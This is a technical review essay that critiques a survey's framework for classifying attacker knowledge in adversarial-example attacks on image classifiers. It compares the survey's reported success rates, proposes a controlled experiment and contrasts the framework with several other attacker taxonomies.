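The choice of target also has a large effect on the success rate. Gubri and colleagues varied the target while keeping the surrogates, images and budget the same. The success rate of LGV alone ranged from 95.4% on ResNet-50 to 25.3% on Inception-v3. A researcher could therefore make transfer look easy or hard by choosing the targets.

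*SoK* also omits its weakest transferable result when it draws the conclusion. SSAH fooled VGG-16 only 19.14% of the time, which is below the 29.86% ordinary error rate that *SoK* borrows for the same architecture. The SSAH figure probably counts only images that the model had classified correctly, which makes it hard to compare with BIA's. LGV's figures have the same problem, but *SoK* keeps them.

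### Transfer to defended models

The evidence for defended models is weaker. Four of AEG's five defended targets used ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on adversarial examples computed on other models. The fifth, from Madry and colleagues, was trained on adversarial examples computed on the model itself as training progressed. AEG's success rate on that model was only 21.6%, compared with the model's error rate of 12.9% on unaltered images.

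AEG added 8.7 percentage points to the Madry model's error rate. A³ added an average of 29.6 points across its twelve models, and at least 24.4 on each. The two attacks were tested on different models, so the comparison doesn't measure how much knowing the parameters helps an attacker, but it gives no reason to think that transfer attacks are nearly as effective as white-box attacks against this kind of defence. The survey has no white-box results for the four ensemble-trained models.

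The white-box results on defended models also vary greatly between algorithms. Three attacks targeted the same network, which was trained with a method called TRADES and had an ordinary error rate of 15.08%.

| Attack | Information according to *SoK* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SSAH | Parameters, data from the same distribution | 21.32% |
| A³ | Parameters, data from the same distribution, loss function | 46.99% |
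| ACG | Parameters, loss function | 47.18% |

SSAH and A³ differ by almost 26 points, although their attackers have nearly the same information. Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that knowing the loss function explains the gap, surely rightly, since an attacker who has the parameters can choose any loss. They conclude that SSAH uses its information inefficiently. SSAH may have been built for a different purpose, since the paper's title emphasizes imperceptible changes.

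This gap between two white-box attackers is more than three times the 7.3-point gap between transferable and white-box attacks on undefended models. When the algorithm alone can make that much difference, a comparison with one or two algorithms per kind of attacker can't show how much an attacker's information helps.

### Which of the six takeaways hold up

*SoK* ends with six takeaways. The call for standard evaluation frameworks has the best support, partly because the survey illustrates the benefit. The survey's clearest comparison is between ACG and A³, the only attacks in it that used RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. Fenaux and Kerschbaum could therefore compare them on the same twelve models. The two success rates never differed by more than one percentage point, and A³ was slightly ahead on eleven of the models.

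*SoK*'s request for more tests on defended models is also reasonable. Only one paper in the evaluation tested defended models on ImageNet, and only four did so on CIFAR-10. White-box success rates on undefended models are so close to 100% that they hardly separate good attacks from mediocre ones. But *SoK* goes too far when it says that papers without defended models contribute little. The success rates of transferable attacks still vary widely on undefended models, and Gubri and colleagues used that variation to study why transfer works.

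The claim that "undefended models are broken" holds for attackers who have the model's parameters or enough queries, but not for every attacker who relies on transfer and has a small budget. LGV, for example, scored only 25.3% on Inception-v3. *SoK* also reports that the best attack on defended CIFAR-10 models did worse than the worst attack on undefended ones. That is true of the averages but not of every individual model, since AEG scored 0.244 and 0.232 on two defended models, higher than BIA's 0.219 on an undefended one.

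The evidence partly supports *SoK*'s takeaway about information categories. *SoK* claims that data and training information add little for an attacker who has the parameters, which fits the near tie between ACG and A³. It also claims that training data are critical for transfer, because BIA with other data reached 47.19% on CIFAR-10, while AEG reached 87.0% and 92.62%. But BIA and AEG use different algorithms, surrogates and targets, so the gap may not be due to the data. The experiments within *Adversarial Example Games* are better evidence that training data help, though they don't keep the number of images fixed.

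The survey can't show whether transferable attacks need training information. The two summary tables in *SoK* list fifteen transferable variants, all with some training information, so there are none without it for comparison. For thirteen of them, the entry is the defender's whole training function, even for LGV, which didn't need it. The complaint that papers don't state their assumptions is fair, at least for LGV.

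The claim about the difficulty of transfer is plausible for undefended models if the attacker has a large budget and a surrogate similar to the target. The survey doesn't establish it for small budgets, dissimilar architectures or adversarially trained models.

### The missing experiment

A controlled experiment would vary only the attacker's information. CIFAR-10 is small enough to make this practical. Researchers could split its 50,000 training images into two halves and use one half to train several target models of each of two architectures, with and without adversarial training.

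Some attackers would have the parameters, some the scores and some the labels, with query budgets of 1,000 and 10,000 for the last two groups. The rest would have no access to the target and would train surrogates under every combination of these conditions:

| Information | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The target's, or a different one |
| Data | The target's half, the other half, or 25,000 images of the same classes from another collection |
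| Training | The defender's exact function, or a standard procedure chosen without knowing it |

This gives twelve kinds of surrogate. Each is trained on 25,000 images, so a difference between the two halves can't come from the number of images. Madry and colleagues' two copies are already a model for the training comparison, since they have the same architecture and only one was trained adversarially. *SoK* codes both attackers but doesn't use their results.

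Every attacker would alter the same 2,000 test images, all of which the targets classify correctly, with L∞ budgets of 2, 4 and 8. The researchers would try several algorithms for each attacker, choose the best on separate images, and report its success rate on the test images. If one attacker's information dominates another's, the better-informed attacker should also get the other's algorithms, because the simulation argument shows that the better-informed attacker could run them. Otherwise, a weak white-box algorithm could again make the parameters look less useful than they are.

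With 2,000 images, chance alone would move a success rate near 50% by about two percentage points in either direction. Differences between training runs can be larger. Gubri and colleagues repeated their tests three times with new surrogates and images, and some success rates had standard deviations of more than three points. Each condition therefore needs several surrogates as well as several targets.

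*SoK*'s conclusion about transfer would hold if the best surrogates came within a few points of the attackers who had the target's parameters, including on adversarially trained targets and at the smaller budgets. The claim that the defender's exact function is essential to attackers would be wrong if surrogates trained with it did no better than those trained with a standard procedure.

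## Other ways of classifying attacker knowledge

Researchers were classifying attackers by what they know long before Fenaux and Kerschbaum proposed their oracles. Most of the other schemes use fewer, broader categories, which makes them easier to apply. Some also cover things the oracles leave out, such as how much data the attacker has and whether the attacker can change the target model.

### From a single scale to separate questions

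*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) ranks five attackers on a neural network, from strongest to weakest:

1. The attacker has the training data, the training algorithm and the architecture.
2. The attacker has the architecture and the parameters.
3. The attacker has a surrogate dataset but doesn't know the architecture.
4. The attacker can query the network.
5. The attacker has pairs of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs.

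A single scale has to rank attackers who aren't really comparable. This one ranks surrogate data above queries, although neither dominates the other in the oracle scheme. Square Attack's perfect success rate in one test and LGV's weak results against Inception-v3 suggest that queries are often more useful in practice.

The top of the scale is debatable too. Repeating the defender's training with a different random seed produces a different network, so an attacker who has the actual parameters would usually do better than one who can only repeat the training. The paper describes its strongest attacker as having perfect knowledge of the network, which presumably includes the parameters, but doesn't list them among the things that attacker has.

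The weakest attacker has no counterpart in *SoK*'s catalogue. The paper compares this attacker to a codebreaker who has some messages and their encrypted versions but can't choose the messages. An author could represent this attacker with an oracle that returns a random user's photograph and the label the service gave it.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) sorts attacks by several criteria instead of one scale, including how the attacker reaches the model. Some attackers control the exact input, while others can only put something in front of a sensor. For instance, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and an object-recognition model still misclassified the photographs. In the adversarial example game, the attacker submits the exact image, so representing an attack through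 a camera would require making the camera part of the defender's classification procedure.

The same paper ranks attackers by what they can do during training. The weakest can read some of the training data. Stronger attackers add their own examples ("injection") or alter existing ones ("modification"), and the strongest tamper with the learning algorithm ("logic corruption").

The paper treats attacker knowledge less carefully. Its definition of "white box" covers anyone with some information about the model or its original training data, even a summary of the data. Yet its table of published attacks includes black-box attackers with access to the training data.

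### One entry for each component

Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018) describes an attacker's knowledge with four components, which are the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the parameters w. A hat marks a component that the attacker has only estimated or replaced. The tuple (D, X, f, w) represents an attacker who knows everything, while (D̂, X, f, ŵ) represents one who knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect similar data and train a surrogate.

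Three of the components correspond roughly to the oracles for training data, training function and parameters. The fourth, features, has no corresponding oracle. This hardly matters for image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels, but it matters for a malware detector, which might examine a program's permissions, its network addresses or something else. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* notes that an attacker may know neither the features a model uses nor the classes it can output. The four components don't specify what the model returns to a query, so an attacker who sees scores and one who sees only labels can have the same description.

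Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). The name stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Instances are the training examples the attacker knows, and leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. A malware author, for example, can usually add harmless code to a program but can't remove the part that does the damage. The attacker's knowledge can be partial, whereas O_D returns all the training data. Like *Wild Patterns*, FAIL has no separate component for the target model's replies.

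The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers far more than adversarial examples. It classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities include control over training data, the model and source code, so the taxonomy can describe attackers who are outside *SoK*'s game. But it keeps the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box for knowledge. Its grey-box attackers include one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has the parameters but not the training data, so readers can't tell from the label "grey-box" whether the attacker can compute a gradient.

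### Suya and colleagues' grid

Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023 in which the attacker doesn't have the target's parameters. Earlier surveys had grouped such attacks by method. Their survey groups them by what the attacker needs, on four axes:

| Axis | Categories, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final image | None; allowed |
| Feedback on each query | Label; top-k scores; all scores |
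| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

Overlap here means overlap between distributions, so data from the same distribution as the target's count as complete overlap even if the two datasets share no images.

Feedback matters only if the attacker can send queries, so the axes give a grid of 24 cells. Twelve are empty because Suya and colleagues knew of no attack designed for those situations. Eight of these are for attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. Three are for attackers who see top-k scores, and the last is for an attacker who sees only labels and has a little partly overlapping data.

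Both of the larger gaps matter in practice. An attacker can easily download a million loosely related photographs, but rarely has access to a company's own photographs. Many commercial services return only the top few scores.

Pretrained models form a sub-axis. An attacker who downloads a model benefits from its training data without having that data. The survey therefore records the attacker as having no data, and uses the model's training data to decide the quality category. This describes a downloaded model better than *SoK*'s catalogue does.

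The convention also makes one gap look larger than it is. Suya and colleagues classify Beyond ImageNet Attack under pretrained models with too little data, because they consider such attacks to use no additional data. But the attacker trained a generator on ImageNet photographs, which someone with only the downloaded model couldn't have done. The attack seems to belong in the cell for plenty of non-overlapping data and no queries, which the grid shows as empty. The corresponding cells for attackers with queries may really be empty.

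### More information, worse attack

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to top-k scores to test whether a method from a better-studied setting could fill one of these gaps. The existing attack, a version of NES, estimates gradients to move an image of the target class towards the original. The new attack uses Square Attack's random changes instead of estimated gradients.

NES uses a fixed threshold to decide when to bring the image closer to the original. This worked badly with random changes, so the new attack starts with a threshold of 1 and halves it after ten failed attempts in a row. Both attacks had a limit of 100,000 queries and received only the top class and its score.

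The new attack's success rate exceeded 30%, well above that of NES, but it still mostly lost to the label-only SignFlip.

This doesn't contradict the ordering, because an attacker who sees the score can ignore it and run SignFlip.

For the same reason, a new attack should at least match every published attack that works with less information. For example, someone who proposes an attack that uses scores and the exact architecture should look for competing attacks in all seven positions below it in the grid of model information.

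A top-1 interface returns only the top class and its score, and the missing scores mainly affect targeted attackers. Most untargeted attacks that use scores need only the score of the true class. That class stays on top until the attack succeeds, so these attacks work on a top-1 interface unchanged.

### A baseline with the same surrogates

The second experiment examined a published claim about ODS-RGF, an attack that Tashiro and colleagues had proposed. ODS-RGF queries the target for scores and uses four surrogate models to choose the directions in which it changes the image. It needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but Square Attack uses no surrogates.

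Suya and colleagues built a simple attack, Hybrid-Square, that uses the same four surrogates. It first computes adversarial examples on the surrogates and sends them to the target. It then runs Square Attack only on the images that fail to transfer. The experiment otherwise followed Tashiro and colleagues' set-up:

| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
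| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

Hybrid-Square needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and succeeded on every image, so ODS-RGF was not the best attack for someone with these surrogates. Hybrid-Square's average probably combines two very different groups of images, those that transferred and those that then needed Square Attack. If the second group needed about 2,300 queries each, like the average image under Square Attack, it can have included only about one image in twenty.

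Suya and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it covers only one setting, but the same mistake is easy to make whenever a paper lists its own attacker's information and not the baseline's. In oracle notation, the original comparison is {O_S, O_P} against {O_S}, where O_P returns the pretrained surrogates, so the unequal information would have been obvious.

### Attackers who help each other

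*Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, June 2026) studies attackers who share what they learn. An attacker searching for an adversarial example may send thousands of queries and discard most of the replies, which another attacker could use to train a copy of the model.

In one experiment, the attacker had to work out whether men made up 45% or 55% of the people in a model's training photographs. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the attacker was right 70% of the time with comparison models trained independently of the target, and 98% or 99% of the time with comparison models copied from the target through queries. A list of oracles describes what an attacker has at the start, so its author needs to consider what other attackers could supply.

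Duddu and colleagues describe each attacker in seven parts. Three of them concern access and data:

- Access to the model can be none, black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box and grey-box attackers may see labels, top-k scores or all scores, and grey-box means that the attacker knows the architecture and training settings but not the parameters.
- The number of queries can be none, one, k or unlimited.
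- The attacker's data can have no overlap, partial overlap or full overlap with the training data, and the attacker may or may not have the true labels of the data used to evaluate the attack.

The other parts are the attacker's goal, their role, whether they break the rules of that role, and whether they adapt their queries to earlier replies. Duddu and colleagues include no entry for the defence because they assume the attacker knows it.

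They also use "overlap" differently from Suya and colleagues:

| The attacker's data | Oracle | Suya and colleagues | Duddu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | O_D | Complete overlap | Full overlap |
| Other data from the same distribution | O_D′ | Complete overlap | No overlap |
| Data from a different distribution | O_E | Partial or no overlap | No clear category |

The same "no overlap" images can therefore count as the best data short of the training set itself in one scheme and as the worst data in the other. The oracles are clearer on this point than either scheme.

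### Three attackers in three schemes

Suppose three people want the bird service to mislabel a robin, and each may send 1,000 queries.

- The surrogate attacker sees only labels, and has downloaded a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but no images.
- The top-score attacker sees the predicted species and its score, and has neither data nor a model.
- The fine-tuning attacker sees only labels, but can upload 500 labelled photographs, which the company uses to train its model further.

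The table leaves out the robin photograph and the limit on changes, which are the same for all three.

| Attacker | Oracles | Suya and colleagues | Duddu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | O_L with k = 1,000; O_P, which the author has to add | Queries; labels; too little data; partial overlap; pretrained model | Client; black-box with labels; k queries; no data |
| Top-score | A new oracle between O_L and O_S, with k = 1,000 | Queries; top-k scores; no data, filed under "no overlap" | Client; black-box with top-k scores; k queries; no data |
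| Fine-tuning | O_L with k = 1,000; nothing for the upload | Outside the taxonomy | Client and data provider; malicious; black-box with labels; k queries; partial overlap |

**The surrogate attacker.** *SoK*'s printed catalogue would replace the downloaded model with other data and training information, which this attacker doesn't have. Suya and colleagues' scheme fits better, but someone has to judge whether ImageNet partly overlaps with photographs from the company's reserves. If it does, the attacker belongs in one of the empty cells. Duddu and colleagues' seven parts don't include the downloaded model, so they don't distinguish this attacker from one who has only the labels. This omission is serious because surrogates reduced Square Attack's queries by about 95%.

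Both sets of broad categories already cover the top-score attacker. Neither of the closest published oracles fits, because O_L gives the attacker too little information and O_S gives too much. However, the "top-k" category doesn't distinguish an attacker who sees one score from one who sees 200, whereas a new oracle would specify the number.

**The fine-tuning attacker.** In the adversarial example game, the defender trains the target before the attacker acts. If the attacker could then upload photographs for further training, the target would change. Labels from before and after the upload would describe different models, but the ordering assumes a single model. To cover this attacker, an author would need to add a step to the game in which the attacker submits photographs and the defender trains again.

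Suya and colleagues explicitly exclude targets that change or that someone may have poisoned. Duddu and colleagues can describe the upload by the attacker's role. They distinguish eight roles, including suppliers of data, code or a starting model, people who train the model, and ordinary clients. The role shows what the attacker can interfere with but not how much, so it doesn't distinguish someone who uploads 500 photographs to a company that already has 50,000 from someone who uploads 50,000. Papernot and colleagues' term "injection" describes the action more exactly but also leaves out the amount.

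### Data quantity and computing time

Of the three, only Suya and colleagues grade the amount of data, and they use two levels. Whether a dataset is large enough depends on the task and on what else the attacker has. Five hundred bird photographs are probably too few to train a classifier from scratch, but may be enough to adapt a downloaded ResNet-50. Suya and colleagues suggest setting a threshold, such as requiring a surrogate's accuracy to be within a certain percentage of the target's. With oracles, an author can state the exact size of the dataset, but the symbol O_D′ is the same for 100 images and 100,000.

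None of the three schemes records how long the attacker's own computer has to run. Suya and colleagues show that this can change which attack looks best. They compared eleven transfer attacks, first with 100 steps each and then with 30 minutes for each batch of five images. With equal steps, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. With equal time, MIDI-FGSM won because it was almost twice as fast. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough.

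The better attack can also depend on whether queries or computing time is more limited. Of two label-only attacks, BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were scarce, but RayS did far better for the same amount of local computing time. An attacker who fears detection might choose BayesOpt, while one with unlimited queries to a model in a sealed device at home would prefer RayS.

A transfer attacker with time to spare still has to decide when to stop, and without queries can't see whether success on the target is rising or falling. In the same tests, the images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on an ordinary target kept rising for hundreds of seconds. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept increasing.

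### Precision or ease of use

Broad categories make large surveys possible. Suya and colleagues placed 164 attacks in their grid, and Duddu and colleagues list 366 papers across seven kinds of attack, although some papers may appear under more than one kind. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, by contrast, coded twenty papers, and made mistakes even with PGD, their worked example.

Fewer categories leave fewer chances for error, but coders still need conventions, and readers have to know them. For example, Suya and colleagues' grid has no separate category for an attacker with no data, so that attacker appears under "no overlap". The grid also puts an attacker with a hundred queries in the same cell as one with a million, although the difference could decide whether a label-only attack succeeds.

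The grid is better for finding neglected problems in a survey. Claiming that a defence is secure requires more detail, though not necessarily formal notation. One sentence can cover everything in the corresponding list of oracles except the task and the limit on changes: "The attacker sees labels, may send 1,000 queries, has a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and no images, and knows the defence." Oracles are worth the extra work for proving that a result for one attacker also applies to another, because the proof depends on exactly what each attacker receives.

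### Have later papers adopted the oracles?

A single search of arXiv preprints for the framework's name and its authors' names found no later paper that uses the oracles. The search didn't include citation indexes, news or the wider web, so it could easily have missed some.

Duddu and colleagues use black-box, grey-box and white-box for their threat model instead of the framework, with the same three kinds of reply as Suya and colleagues. They had good reason to consider the framework, since they also work mainly at the University of Waterloo, needed a way to describe attackers precisely, and cite *SoK*. They cite it as a source on adversarial examples and in a footnote about the word "adaptive", which they reserve for attackers who adjust their queries to earlier replies.

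This doesn't necessarily mean they found the oracles inadequate. Their work also covers poisoned training data and privacy attacks, which *SoK*'s game was not designed for, and they needed categories they could apply to hundreds of papers. For researchers who study only image classifiers, the gaps in the catalogue are probably a more immediate obstacle.
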